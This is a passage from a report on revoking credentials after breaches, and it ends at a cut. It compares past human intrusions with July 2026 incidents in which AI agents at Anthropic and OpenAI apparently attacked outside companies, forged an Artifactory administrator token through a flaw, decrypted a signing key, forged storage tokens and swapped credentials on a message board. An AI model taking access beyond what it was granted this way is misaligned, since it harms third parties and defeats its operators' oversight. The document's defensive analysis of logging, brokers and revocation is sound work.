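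Sealing the credentials is probably the best compromise. The laboratory copies each one into an encrypted store that only a few responders can open, and replaces it in the working transcript with a label such as "database password 3". Investigators can then follow how the agent used the credential without seeing it. Once the issuer has confirmed the revocation and nobody needs the credential as evidence, the laboratory can destroy the sealed copy and keep the labelled transcript. It should wait for the issuer's confirmation before publishing the transcript, in case it left a credential unlabelled.

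Anthropic has not said in its two reports how it handles the credentials in its transcripts. To protect the affected organisations, it declined in July to release more transcripts.

### Deadlines for disclosure

The best-known deadline is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. As it took effect in 2018, the regulation gives an organisation responsible for personal data 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to report it to its regulator, with some exceptions. If the regulation applied to a company that first heard of a breach from Anthropic on 27 July, its 72 hours would have started then, no matter when Claude had taken the data. The regulator receiving the report cannot revoke credentials.

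Contracts can set shorter deadlines. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with AI developers and testing firms require notice of incidents that start in a supplier's systems and reach their own. Such terms help customers, but a company that Claude attacks may have no contract with either Anthropic or Irregular. Claude attacked one company because its name resembled a fictional one.

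In a letter about the Meta incident in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged in September that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, and said it was working on one.

A deadline for warning victims that starts when the laboratory discovers an incident would do little by itself to speed up revocation. A 24-hour limit would have moved Anthropic's calls two days earlier, from Monday 27 July to Saturday 25 July. If Anthropic had searched its transcripts every week and caught the earliest April run, it could have warned that run's victim at least 78 days sooner.

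## How fast and how completely past breaches were cleaned up

Human intruders were stealing tokens and keys long before AI agents did, and several victims have published dates for each step of their clean-up. These dates show whether a response failed on speed, because the team learned of the theft late or took too long to revoke what it knew about, or on coverage, because it revoked most of what the intruder took but missed something.

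The table gives the main cases. The first three happened before 2025, so they reflect older systems and habits. In the theft column, "by" marks the date of the first known use, so the real exposure may have been longer.

| Breach and credentials | Theft | Detection | Revocation | Disclosure | Left out at first | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircleCI: all customers' GitHub tokens | 22 Dec 2022 | 29 Dec | 31 Dec to 7 Jan | 5 Jan 2023 | None known | 9 to 16 days |
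| Cloudflare after the Okta breach: thousands of credentials | 18 Oct 2023 | 23 Nov, for those left out | 23 Nov, for one of them | Early 2024 | 4 | 36 days for that one |
| Internet Archive: keys and tokens, number unknown | About 28 Sept 2024 | Early October | Unknown | October 2024 | At least a support-desk token | At least 22 days for that token |
| Salesloft Drift: tokens for Salesforce | By 8 Aug 2025 | 20 Aug | 20 Aug | 20 Aug, without mention of theft | None known | At least 12 days |
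| Salesloft Drift: tokens for Google email | By 9 Aug 2025 | 28 Aug | 28 Aug | 28 Aug | All of them | At least 19 days |
| Cloudflare: 104 API tokens in data stolen through Drift | 17 Aug 2025 | 26 to 29 Aug | 26 to 29 Aug | 2 Sept | None known | 9 to 12 days |
| Trivy: the project's automation credentials | Late Feb 2026 | By 1 March | From 1 March, over a few days | 1 March | At least one | Unknown; the intruder had access for at least 21 days |
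| European Commission: an AWS key | 19 March 2026 | 24 March | 25 March | 27 March | None known | 6 days |

### Slow detection and slow revocation

CircleCI builds and tests its customers' software, so it stores many of the credentials the software needs. According to CircleCI, an intruder used malware on an engineer's laptop to steal a logged-in session in December 2022, then used it to copy customers' keys and tokens on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also took the encryption keys from a running program.

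CircleCI's antivirus software missed the malware, and the company's first warning came from a customer on 29 December. *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI* (Moisset, 2023) describes an earlier sign. Daniel Hückmann, a security engineer, had stored a decoy AWS key in his CircleCI account, and on 27 December he received an alert that someone had apparently tried to use it. No legitimate program uses a decoy key, so even one attempt is suspicious.

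CircleCI began replacing its customers' GitHub tokens at 04:00 on 31 December and finished 171.5 hours later, or about a week. It took that long even though CircleCI got GitHub to raise its limit on how many requests it accepts in a given time. Replacing the tokens for Bitbucket, a similar service, took 3 hours and 35 minutes with help from its owner, Atlassian. CircleCI doesn't give the number of tokens for either service, so Bitbucket may have had far fewer. Even so, a company that holds tokens for many customers should know in advance the request limits of the services that issue them. If a service accepted 5,000 revocations an hour, revoking half a million tokens would take 100 hours.

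CircleCI also did the work in a risky order. It started replacing tokens four and a half days before it shut off the compromised employee's account, and it replaced its production machines only after that. An intruder who still had access could have copied the new tokens. This probably didn't happen, since CircleCI's last record of unauthorised activity is from 22 December. The company still told customers that only what they had entered after 5 January could be considered secure.

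Customers had to replace the credentials for their own systems, and they first heard about the theft at 02:30 on 5 January, two weeks after it happened. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records that the ministry declared an incident that morning and finished its repairs on 1 February, 27 days later. If its last stored secret worked until then, that secret was exposed for 41 days. CircleCI released a script that listed customers' stored secrets and updated its software so they could check when each one had last changed, which suggests that many customers had trouble working out what to replace. By the time CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to their other systems.

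Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, revoked tokens much faster in August 2025, but it also discovered the theft late. Its Drift product is a website chatbot that customers can connect to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page of security notices, the intrusion began on 22 March. The intruder first got into Salesloft's GitHub account and later into Drift's AWS environment, which held the tokens for customers' connections. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens to take data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August.

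Salesloft detected the problem on 20 August and revoked the Salesforce tokens the same day. It also replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. Replacing the keys is much quicker than replacing tokens one by one, as CircleCI had done, but every customer then has to reconnect.

Customers learned from the notice of 20 August that they should reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but not that anyone had stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). The notice therefore gave them no reason to check what else an intruder might have taken. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, heard on 23 August that it was one of the victims. The intruder had copied the text of its customer support cases six days earlier, in just over three minutes.

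Some customers had pasted passwords and tokens into those support cases. Cloudflare wrote tools to scan the stolen text, found 104 of its API tokens and replaced each one as soon as it turned up. It saw no suspicious use of any of them. Revoking the Drift tokens had ended the intruder's access to Salesforce, but it could not protect credentials in text the intruder had already copied.

### What the first clean-up left out

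Salesloft first revoked only the tokens for the connection to Salesforce, where it had seen data theft, and said that customers who did not use that connection were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's investigators found that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, eight days after the Salesforce ones. Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. Salesloft could have assumed this on 20 August, since it knew the intruder had stolen tokens from a system that held many kinds.

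API keys took longer still. Salesloft could not revoke the keys that customers had created in other companies' services, so it asked customers to revoke them, one service at a time. It took Drift offline on 5 September. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated and dated the end of the intrusion to the same day, 16 days after the first revocation. Salesloft's summary does not explain what happened in those last days, so the date may only mark the shutdown. But the date fits poorly with Salesloft's assurance in August that it saw no ongoing malicious activity.

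Some of the secrets stolen in the Drift breach may have worked for months. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reports that Gainsight, whose software also connects to Salesforce, had confirmed it was a victim of that breach. In November 2025, Salesforce found signs of unauthorised access through Gainsight's applications. It revoked all of their access and refresh tokens at once, which cut off every Gainsight customer using Salesforce, whether or not an intruder had reached them. teiss, a security news site, reports that the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have used secrets from the Drift breach to enter 285 more Salesforce accounts. If that is true, at least one secret stolen in August still worked about three months later, but the group has an interest in exaggerating.

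Cloudflare's response to an earlier breach shows how a small oversight can leave a cleanup incomplete. In October 2023 an intruder in the support system of Okta, the login company, found a token that gave access to some of Cloudflare's systems. Another Okta customer, BeyondTrust, had warned Okta on 2 October, but the intruder still had access more than two weeks later. Cloudflare detected the use of its token more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. Cloudflare then set out to replace every credential the breach had exposed.

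Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials after the breach but left out a service token and three service accounts that staff wrongly believed were unused, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. On 14 November, 27 days after the breach, the intruder began trying credentials on Cloudflare's systems. They failed on Okta's login page and Cloudflare's customer dashboard but worked on an isolated AWS environment. Within 31 hours of the first attempts, the intruder had also reached the company's internal wiki and bug database.

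A high completion rate offers little protection here, because an intruder can try every credential. Suppose a team replaces 4,996 of 5,000 credentials, or 99.92%. An intruder who tries one a second will find one that still works within 84 minutes. Revoking the four that Cloudflare left out would also have caused little disruption. Revoking an unused credential breaks nothing, and if the credential turns out to be in use, the team can tell who was using it from the program that stops working.

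One of the four, an account for the planning software Smartsheet, had administrator rights over the bug database. The intruder used it to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and later to install a remote-control program called Sliver. The intruder also read Cloudflare's internal tickets about replacing secrets and its response to the Okta breach.

Cloudflare received an alert at 16:00 on 23 November. Staff disabled the stolen Smartsheet account 35 minutes later and the intruder's own account 48 minutes after that. But the last recorded activity came at 10:44 the next morning, 18 hours after the Smartsheet account was disabled. The intruder was presumably using Sliver, which staff removed at 11:59.

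Cloudflare might have avoided its cleanup if it had revoked four credentials that it thought nobody needed. It could not be sure that it had found everything, so it replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled every machine in its global network. It also sent equipment from a new data centre back to the manufacturers for inspection, and replaced the hardware although they found nothing. The work was the company's highest priority for more than a month.

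Most of what is known about the Internet Archive's failure comes from the intruder. *Internet Archive data theft*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), dates the theft to 28 September 2024 because the newest account in the stolen user database was created that day. On 20 October, people who had written to the Archive received emails from its account at Zendesk, a customer support service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stolen Access Tokens Lead to New Internet Archive Breach* reports that the sender accused the Archive of failing to replace many of the keys exposed in its GitLab code repositories. One was a Zendesk token that gave access to more than 800,000 support tickets.

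The emails are good evidence that this token still worked, whatever the sender's motives. If the intruder took it by 28 September, it was exposed for at least 22 days. Abrams (2024), in *Internet Archive breached again through stolen access tokens*, writes that the Archive had been warned repeatedly about the stolen tokens. The Archive had also been taking services offline and repairing them for much of October, and a small organisation doing that can easily put off revoking a support-desk token.

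### Trivy's incomplete rotation

Many organisations run Trivy, a free security scanner, automatically each time they build software, so an attacker who can change Trivy can steal credentials from all of them. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy's build system in late February 2026. The team disclosed the theft and replaced credentials on 1 March, but some credentials that the attackers could use remained valid.

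At 17:43 on 19 March, the attackers used one of them to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub tool to code that stole credentials. They also published a malicious version of the scanner. Aqua reports that the team contained the attack at 20:38, less than three hours later. But it tells users of the GitHub tool to treat anything they ran up to 05:40 the next morning, nine hours after containment, as compromised. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

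Sources give two explanations for what went wrong on 1 March. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, states that the team took a few days to revoke the credentials instead of revoking them all at the same time. The attackers could have used a token that was still valid to copy the new secrets as the team created them. According to the blogger Stéphane Robert, the company BoostSecurity thinks the team was very likely slow to replace one powerful token. At least 33 of the project's automated workflows used that token.

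If OSV is right, the team needed to cut off all the access at once or lock the attackers out first, and a complete list would not have been enough. Replacing one more token promptly might have prevented the second attack if BoostSecurity is right. Neither explanation is certain, because OSV writes only that the attackers "could have" copied new secrets, and BoostSecurity is inferring from public activity. Aqua's description of the rotation as "not fully comprehensive" fits both explanations. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, the maintainer itaysk (2026) announced that the project had since reset everything and that no credential issued before the reset still worked.

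By then, the missed access at Trivy had led to a breach at the European Commission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, is highly confident that an intruder obtained one of the Commission's AWS keys through the Trivy compromise on 19 March. The Commission had installed the malicious version of Trivy through its normal software updates. That day, the intruder also searched for more secrets and added a new access key to an existing user. The new key would have let the intruder back in if the Commission had revoked only the first one.

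The Commission's security staff received their first alerts on 24 March and disabled the stolen key and the added ones the next day. CERT-EU has found no sign that the intruder moved to the Commission's other AWS accounts, so the cleanup appears to have been thorough. About five of the six days of exposure passed before the first alerts. By the time the Commission acted, the intruder had copied 91.7 GB of compressed data relating to up to 71 users of its web hosting service. ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March.

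### Leaked secrets that nobody revokes

Detailed breach accounts come from organisations that noticed the breach, but many leaked credentials get no response. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) tracks secrets that the company found in public GitHub repositories and that worked when it found them. The company later retested them, in January 2026 according to Cankurt's *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (2026).

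| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Still valid at the later test |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The share of secrets revoked differs surprisingly little between years. Owners or issuers had revoked 23% of the secrets from 2025, which were about six months old on average, and 36% of those from 2022, which were more than three years old. The groups may differ in other ways, but it looks as if people mostly revoke a leaked secret early or not at all.

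Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* reports that in GitGuardian's earlier edition, from 2025, 70% of the 2022 secrets still worked. If the two editions tested the same secrets about a year apart, roughly 9% of the remaining ones stopped working in that year (6 ÷ 70). At that rate, half of the secrets that still work today would stop working within nearly eight years.

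The 64% is a share of the secrets that were still valid when GitGuardian first tested them, not of all leaked secrets. It therefore leaves out secrets that an owner or issuer revoked before that test. These include the quickest responses, such as many of GitHub's automatic revocations of its own tokens. GitGuardian also describes the 2022 secrets as four years old, but one found in December 2022 was only slightly more than three years old when retested.

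The usual way to test a secret is to send a harmless request to the service that issued it and see whether the service accepts it. This is impossible for many secrets, such as the password to a company's private database. GitGuardian (2026) estimates that about 46% of critical secrets have no vendor-provided test, so the survival figures probably leave those out. A valid secret may also give access to nothing of value. But the figures cover only public repositories, and GitGuardian found that internal ones were six times as likely to contain a secret. An agent that gets inside a company could search those too.

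GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers. This calls for more caution about its explanations than about its counts. It writes that teams leave secrets in place because replacing them might cause an outage, and elsewhere that they lack "governance", which it sells. Some owners may never have learned of the leak or may have abandoned the project.

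Truffle Security, which makes the secret-scanning tool TruffleHog, has a similar commercial interest. Cankurt reports that in 2026 the company scanned 7.6 petabytes of public training data on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. They came from 6,003 datasets, an average of 37 each, and included 349 GitHub tokens. Because this is a count at one moment, it doesn't show how long the credentials had been public or what share of all leaked credentials still worked. But it suggests that OpenAI's agents were not especially lucky to find 14 working user tokens in a public dataset.

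### How soon intruders use what they steal

Revoking a stolen credential before anyone uses it prevents all the harm, so a team effectively has until the first use to act. In the breaches above, the European Commission's intruder used the stolen AWS key on the day of the theft. The decoy key at CircleCI went unused for five days, and the four credentials that Cloudflare missed went unused for 27 days.

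The Commission would therefore have had to act within hours. CircleCI had five days, if the intruder treated other customers' keys like the decoy, but it took nine days to start replacing tokens. Cloudflare had almost four weeks and replaced nearly everything in time, so it needed a complete list more than a faster response. These are only three cases, all from breaches that somebody eventually noticed, and a victim may have missed an earlier use of the stolen credentials. They can't establish a typical deadline, but they show that a responder can't count on having several days.

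Part of the reason is that testing stolen credentials takes little effort. The intruder at the Commission ran TruffleHog, which can find AWS keys and check whether they work. The intruder behind the Drift thefts used the same tool on 9 August 2025 to test a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers, but the token was invalid.

How fast intruders spread is harder to compare. In 2023, the intruder at Cloudflare had their own account 22 hours after first accessing the wiki and bug database, but took almost a week to install Sliver. They also paused for nearly three days. In 2025, four and a half days passed between the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and the theft of the support cases, including a pause of almost 48 hours. A responder who detected either intrusion on the first day would have had time to prevent most of the damage.

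According to noze, the agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 had administrator rights in several clusters within seven hours of running their first command, and their whole campaign lasted about 108 hours. A company that took five days to notice a breach, as the European Commission did, would not have noticed this one until after the agents had finished.

These two attacks don't show that agents are generally faster than human intruders. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they made little effort to stay unnoticed for long. Cloudflare attributes the 2023 intrusion to a government's hackers, who probably moved slowly on purpose. The two companies also had different defences. Human intruders already use scripts for the parts of an attack where speed matters most, as the three-minute theft from Cloudflare shows. A fair comparison would need people and agents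 to attack similar systems with similar aims.

The intruder's speed matters much less when a clean-up is incomplete, because a missed credential may go unused for weeks before someone, not necessarily the original thief, tries it. GitGuardian attributes the first theft at Trivy to an automated bot called hackerbot-claw, which Upwind, a cloud security company, describes as an autonomous AI bot. Upwind and others attribute the attack of 19 March to TeamPCP, a known criminal group. It is unclear whether the group ran the bot or got the credentials from whoever did. If credentials stolen by an agent can reach a criminal group in this way, stopping the agent and waiting for further incidents would be a poor test of whether the access is gone.

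## Whether agent frameworks record enough to undo the access

Cloudflare missed four credentials out of thousands because its staff were wrong about which ones were in use. With an AI agent, a responder could have a better list, because the agent's commands pass through software that can record them. For each run, that record should settle six questions:

1. Which credentials did the operator give the run?
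2. Which of these did the run use, and on which services?
3. Which other credentials did it come to hold?
4. What did it create with any of them, such as tokens, accounts or machines?
5. Which sub-agents (agents that it started or gave work to) received any of them?
6. Can one command revoke everything on the list?

### One credential for many runs

Many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so a log entry for that credential did not show which run had made the request.

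This mattered on 26 June 2026, when an agent used the shared credential to become an administrator. According to OpenAI, the agent first obtained a genuine refresh token, then sent it to Artifactory with a forged access token that listed administrator rights but had an invalid signature. Artifactory should have rejected the forgery but returned a new administrator token with a valid signature. The agents used their new rights to create accounts called "karchive7dee-admin" and "minizfe78", and these names don't identify a run either.

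With a separate credential for each run, the server's log could have linked the request to one run, and responders could have cut off that run without interrupting the others. The agent could still have exploited the flaw, because it needed only a genuine refresh token. With a shared credential, responders have to match log entries against transcripts, which was hard at OpenAI because the transcripts lacked exact times.

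### What three systems document

The table below applies the six questions to one protocol and two cloud services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools through programs called MCP servers. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity and Microsoft Entra Agent ID manage identities and credentials for agents.

"No" means the design does not include the record. "Not documented" means the identity documentation of those dates does not mention the record, so the product may still offer it. The comparison does not cover toolkits for writing agents, such as the OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude's agent tools, LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit.

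| Question | MCP | AgentCore Identity | Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | 28 July and 11 August 2026 | 23 and 30 April, 23 May, 29 and 30 August 2026 | 7, 14 and 17 May, 11 and 22 June 2026 |
| Credentials given | No for local servers; not documented for remote ones | Yes, by agent and user; by run not documented | Yes, by agent or group of agents; by run not documented |
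| Credentials used | Not documented | Yes, for those in its store | Partly: logs show agents' logins |
| Other credentials held | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Things created | Not documented | Partly: AWS describes logs of agents' actions | Partly: logs show changes in the Entra directory |
| Sub-agents that received access | Not documented | Partly: a token can name both user and agent | Not documented |
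| One command to revoke everything | Not documented | Not documented | Partly: one command blocks new tokens for a group of agents |

The documentation for the three frameworks doesn't describe any record of the credentials an agent finds or steals. Even for granted access, their records mostly describe an agent as a whole, which may run thousands of times, but a responder needs to know about one run.

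The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of the record-keeping to whoever builds the software. Its *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorisation optional. A server on the user's own computer normally takes its credentials from settings the computer passes to it, so the protocol plays no part in granting them. A remote server that uses the authorisation rules must accept only tokens issued for that server, which limits where a stolen token works. The protocol does not list the OAuth revocation procedure or token exchange among its supporting standards, but a token issuer may still offer both, because the protocol does not specify how issuers work.

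A list of permissions from the start of an MCP run can also become outdated. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that agents' tasks may last a long time and need more privileges along the way. When a task needs them, the application requests a new token with its earlier permissions plus the new ones. The software has to record every such request so that responders can tell what the run could do by the end.

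Some MCP servers also give an application a handle, such as a shopping-cart number, to send back with later requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity. If a server accepts one anyway, the handle works like a credential and belongs on the responder's list.

AgentCore Identity gives each agent its own entry in a directory. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications* describes logs that identify the agent and any user it is working for. The user's identity may be wrong, however, because a program can put a user's name in a request header for testing, and AWS does not check that name against a login. For real use, AWS recommends a signed token from the organization's login system. A responder who relies on the unverified name could disable the wrong person's access.

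In Entra Agent ID, agents are made from a shared template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, an administrator can disable all agents made from one blueprint or revoke a permission for all of them. The agents authenticate with credentials Microsoft stores on the blueprint, so anyone who stole one of these credentials could presumably request tokens for any agent made from that blueprint.

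Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to block new tokens but not what happens to existing ones. It is safer to assume they work until they expire, as Entra tokens usually do. Administrators can also block every agent identity in the organisation with a login rule. Microsoft recommends creating such rules in report-only mode, so a responder has to switch the rule on before it blocks anything. The rule does not cover older agents that log in as ordinary applications, and agents with their own user accounts need a separate rule.

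Deleting a blueprint is a poor emergency measure because, according to Microsoft, the identities of the blueprint's agents may not be deleted until hours or days later. The log attributes those later deletions to "Delete Agent Identities Task" with no application number, so a responder could mistake them for an intruder's work. The responder also has to compare requests with the login records to tell which came from agents, because Microsoft logs requests from agents' user accounts as requests from users.

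### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service that holds the operator's secrets and gives each run only temporary access. A broker designed for fast revocation would work as follows:

1. The operator stores a long-lived secret in the broker and decides which agents may use it and for what.
2. At the start of a run, the operator's system issues an identity token that proves only which run is making a request.
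3. When the agent calls a tool, the broker checks the identity token and the operator's rules.
4. The broker uses the stored secret to obtain a short-lived access token for one service. It adds the token to the request after the request has left the agent's environment.
5. The broker records the run, the service, the time and the token's identifier.
6. When the run ends, the broker refuses it new tokens and revokes those that are still valid.

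The agent never sees the long-lived secret or the access token, so it can't post either on a message board. The broker's log contains the answers to the first two questions of the test. Step 6 provides the single command for revoking access that came through the broker, though the usual revocation delay still applies.

AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* states that agents never have direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens. AWS also says that AgentCore Identity's store releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it. But AWS's development kit can insert a short-lived token into the agent's code, and an agent that can read that program's memory or output could copy the token. A broker that adds tokens outside the agent's environment would prevent this.

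A broker doesn't stop an agent from misusing access during the run. If the rules allow the agent to delete files, it can delete the wrong ones without seeing a password. The broker is also an attractive target. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from one cloud store, so an operator should keep the broker on a network that agents can reach only through the broker's narrow request interface.

The broker also has to detect that a run has ended, even if the machine crashes without sending a message. One solution is a heartbeat, where the credential works only while the parent program keeps sending signed proofs that it is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes such a design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which losing the parent also ends its descendants' access after a limited time. If the broker required a proof every ten seconds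 and allowed two missed ones, an orphaned agent would lose access in about half a minute, but a short network failure could also cut off healthy agents.

### Passing access to sub-agents

An agent that gives part of a task to a sub-agent may also need to give it access. The simplest way is to hand over a copy of its token, but then the service can't tell the two agents apart. Token exchange, defined in the OAuth standard RFC 8693, gives the sub-agent its own token.

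*AI Agent Identity and On-Behalf-Of Authorization*, a guide from the security company Arcjet, describes how an agent gets a token to act for a user. The agent's software sends the token issuer two tokens, one for the user and one for the agent, and names the service and permissions it needs. The issuer checks both tokens, confirms that this agent may act for this user, then applies its rules and issues a new token.

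The new token can identify both the user who started the request and the application acting for them. Auth0 explains that if the agent logged in as itself, the next service could identify only the application. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announces that AgentCore can issue tokens that name both and have narrower permissions. In AWS's example, an agent working for an employee can query a personnel system that lets employees see only their own pay, without gaining access to everyone else's records.

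A sub-agent can repeat the exchange, and each new token can list the chain of agents behind it. Implementations record this chain differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft for the internet's standards body, proposes a common format because existing standards don't define one for all the kinds of token involved. Without a common format, a responder may have to interpret several formats to trace one chain.

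The chain also doesn't make revocation automatic. RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a single event and leaves it to each implementation whether revoking the old token affects the new one. Suppose an agent's token expires at 11:00, and at 10:50 the agent exchanges it for a sub-agent's token that lasts an hour. If the responder revokes the agent's token at 10:55, the sub-agent may keep access until 11:50. The issuer can prevent this by recording which token each new one came from and revoking them together. It can also refuse to let a new token outlast the old one, which would end the sub-agent's access at 11:00 even if nobody knows the sub-agent exists.

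Chains that cross several organisations are harder to revoke because no single issuer has a record of every token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must not forward the token it received to another service and must instead use a separate token from that service's issuer. Separate tokens keep the logs clearer, but revoking the first doesn't necessarily revoke the second. The responder has to contact both issuers or get the server in the middle to cancel its own token.

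### Sub-agents with more than one parent

Revoking all access below an agent is too broad if a sub-agent also works for somebody else. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of an agent authorised by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If a responder revokes the scheduling agent's access, the shared agent should lose the permissions it got from the scheduling agent but keep those it got from the billing agent. *VERA* therefore proposes revoking individual delegation links, using signed records that let organisations check a link without a central registry.

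Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that when one of a shared agent's permissions is revoked, the agent shouldn't be able to continue the old work under its other permission without a fresh check. In their design, the system moves each continuing task to a permission that doesn't depend on the revoked one, and records the change. If a responder left the shared agent running without these steps, the revoked work could continue under the other permission.

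Both proposals need a history of delegations. A list of current permissions is not enough, because the agent may have passed access on before losing it.

### Proposals for cascading revocation

Research on this problem is recent. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* counts only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. One extends OAuth with credentials for agents and turns permissions written in ordinary language into access rules. The other shows that one agent with an unverifiable identity undermines verification of every agent after it in the chain.

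Several draft protocols would send revocations down such chains. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) summarises the main ones. Two OAuth-based drafts, AAP and DAAP, cover revocation messages and invalidating descendants' access. A third, AIP, adds signed notices, repeated delivery attempts and a way to check the current status if no notice arrives. DRP uses a signed public record of revocations that outsiders can monitor. These designs differ mainly in how they deliver revocations, and each still depends on the receiving service acting on them.

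*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes limiting the number of operations an agent may carry out before the system checks its permission again. This suits fast agents better than a time limit alone, because they can do a great deal in a minute. In a simulation of ten agents in a three-level chain, the fastest method tested still let through about 15 operations while the revocation spread. No credential exceeded its own allowance, but the operations added up across the chain.

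### Revocations that arrive but do not take effect

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a revocation message arrives but some services never act on it. They set up eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. Keycloak sent signed messages in the CAEP format to two receivers, and each receiver passed revocations to four of the gateways.

The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. The receiver accepted and stored every revocation, so the sender recorded each one as delivered, but the receiver's four gateways kept accepting requests. Of 225 requests after each revocation, 112 succeeded and changed a file or database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second set of 30 on newly built machines. When the connection worked, the gateways refused all 225 requests.

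The failure rate was 49.8% because the blocked receiver controlled half the gateways, so it doesn't show how often such a fault happens in practice. But the experiment shows that a message such as "revocation accepted" can be true while half the system still honours the old permission.

In a further test, a working agent chose its own next steps. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 more requests across 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. When the fault was present, it made 344 requests, all of which got through, and 145 changed something. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, and completed few of its tasks, so a stronger agent might have behaved differently.

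Liu and colleagues propose requiring a receipt from every gateway and then checking the files and databases for changes after the revocation. This takes little time for a small system. Their test program took about 3.8 seconds to save receipts from 1,024 gateways one at a time, and less than 8 milliseconds to evaluate them. The method can't check a gateway that nobody has registered.

Repairing failed deliveries also takes extra messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, the team blocked 20% of the direct notices. A system that combined notices with independent repair let through 0.9 outdated requests per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a log. With half the notices blocked, the repair system let through 1.7, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance. Checking the log needed six messages per gateway.

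### Work that no longer needs the credential

A complete list of credentials still doesn't include jobs that are already queued. In Zhu and Wang's example, a message left in a queue can cause a remote program to act on a reservation the agent made, even after the operator has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the agent's process exit.

The software's stop button may not stop this work. Zhu and Wang report that Khan's (2026) study of stop controls in agent frameworks, *Stop Means Stop*, found tasks that continued after a cancellation or timeout and actions that ran again. Khan's solution puts the final check outside the software that runs the agent.

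Zhu and Wang propose marking every task, message and derived credential with the original permission it depends on. To revoke that permission, the issuer first stops creating anything new under it. Each outside service then sets up a fence, which is a check at the moment an action would take effect. The service also reports what it accepted before the fence was in place. The system declares the permission closed only if all the reports match. If a report is missing, the result is "indeterminate".

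In the tests, actions scheduled before a cancellation still took effect when the operator only cancelled the task or when the issuer only stopped creating new permissions. Adding fences blocked these actions, even after a restart. None of the tests used real outside providers, so it is still unknown how many providers would support fences. A service that offers no fence, expiry date or way to query its pending work can't be part of a positive result.

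The procedure does not reverse what the agent has already done. To remove an account the agent created, the responder needs a record of it, which is the fourth item of the test. Reading a password can't be undone, so if the agent read one, the owner has to change it.

### Access that nobody granted

Brokers and delegation records cover access gained through official channels, but the worst parts of the July 2026 incident involved access gained outside them. The table shows what better records could have contributed in five cases.

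| Access | How OpenAI's agents got it | What could have recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory administrator token, 26 June | Shared credential and a flaw | The server's log, if each run had had its own credential |
| Internet route, 8 July | A flaw that needed no shared credential | Network logs, but no credential record |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens, 10 July | Found in a public dataset | A scan of what the agent read |
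| Forged Hugging Face storage tokens, 12 July | Made with a stolen signing key | A scan that caught the key or the forged tokens |
| Artifactory signing key, 19 July | Decrypted from files that earlier agents had left | A scan, if the decrypted key appeared in the output |

A list of granted credentials would have helped directly in only one of these cases. The fifth question also fits the incident badly. Most of the agents that exchanged credentials on the message board came from separate runs, so a record of which agent had started which sub-agent would have missed those exchanges.

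Good records of granted access could still have led responders to the responsible run in June, before agents stole anything from Hugging Face. A responder who can revoke all granted access at once also has more time to trace the rest. But an operator that passed the test only for granted access might believe its list was complete and stop looking too early.

### Looking for secrets in tool outputs

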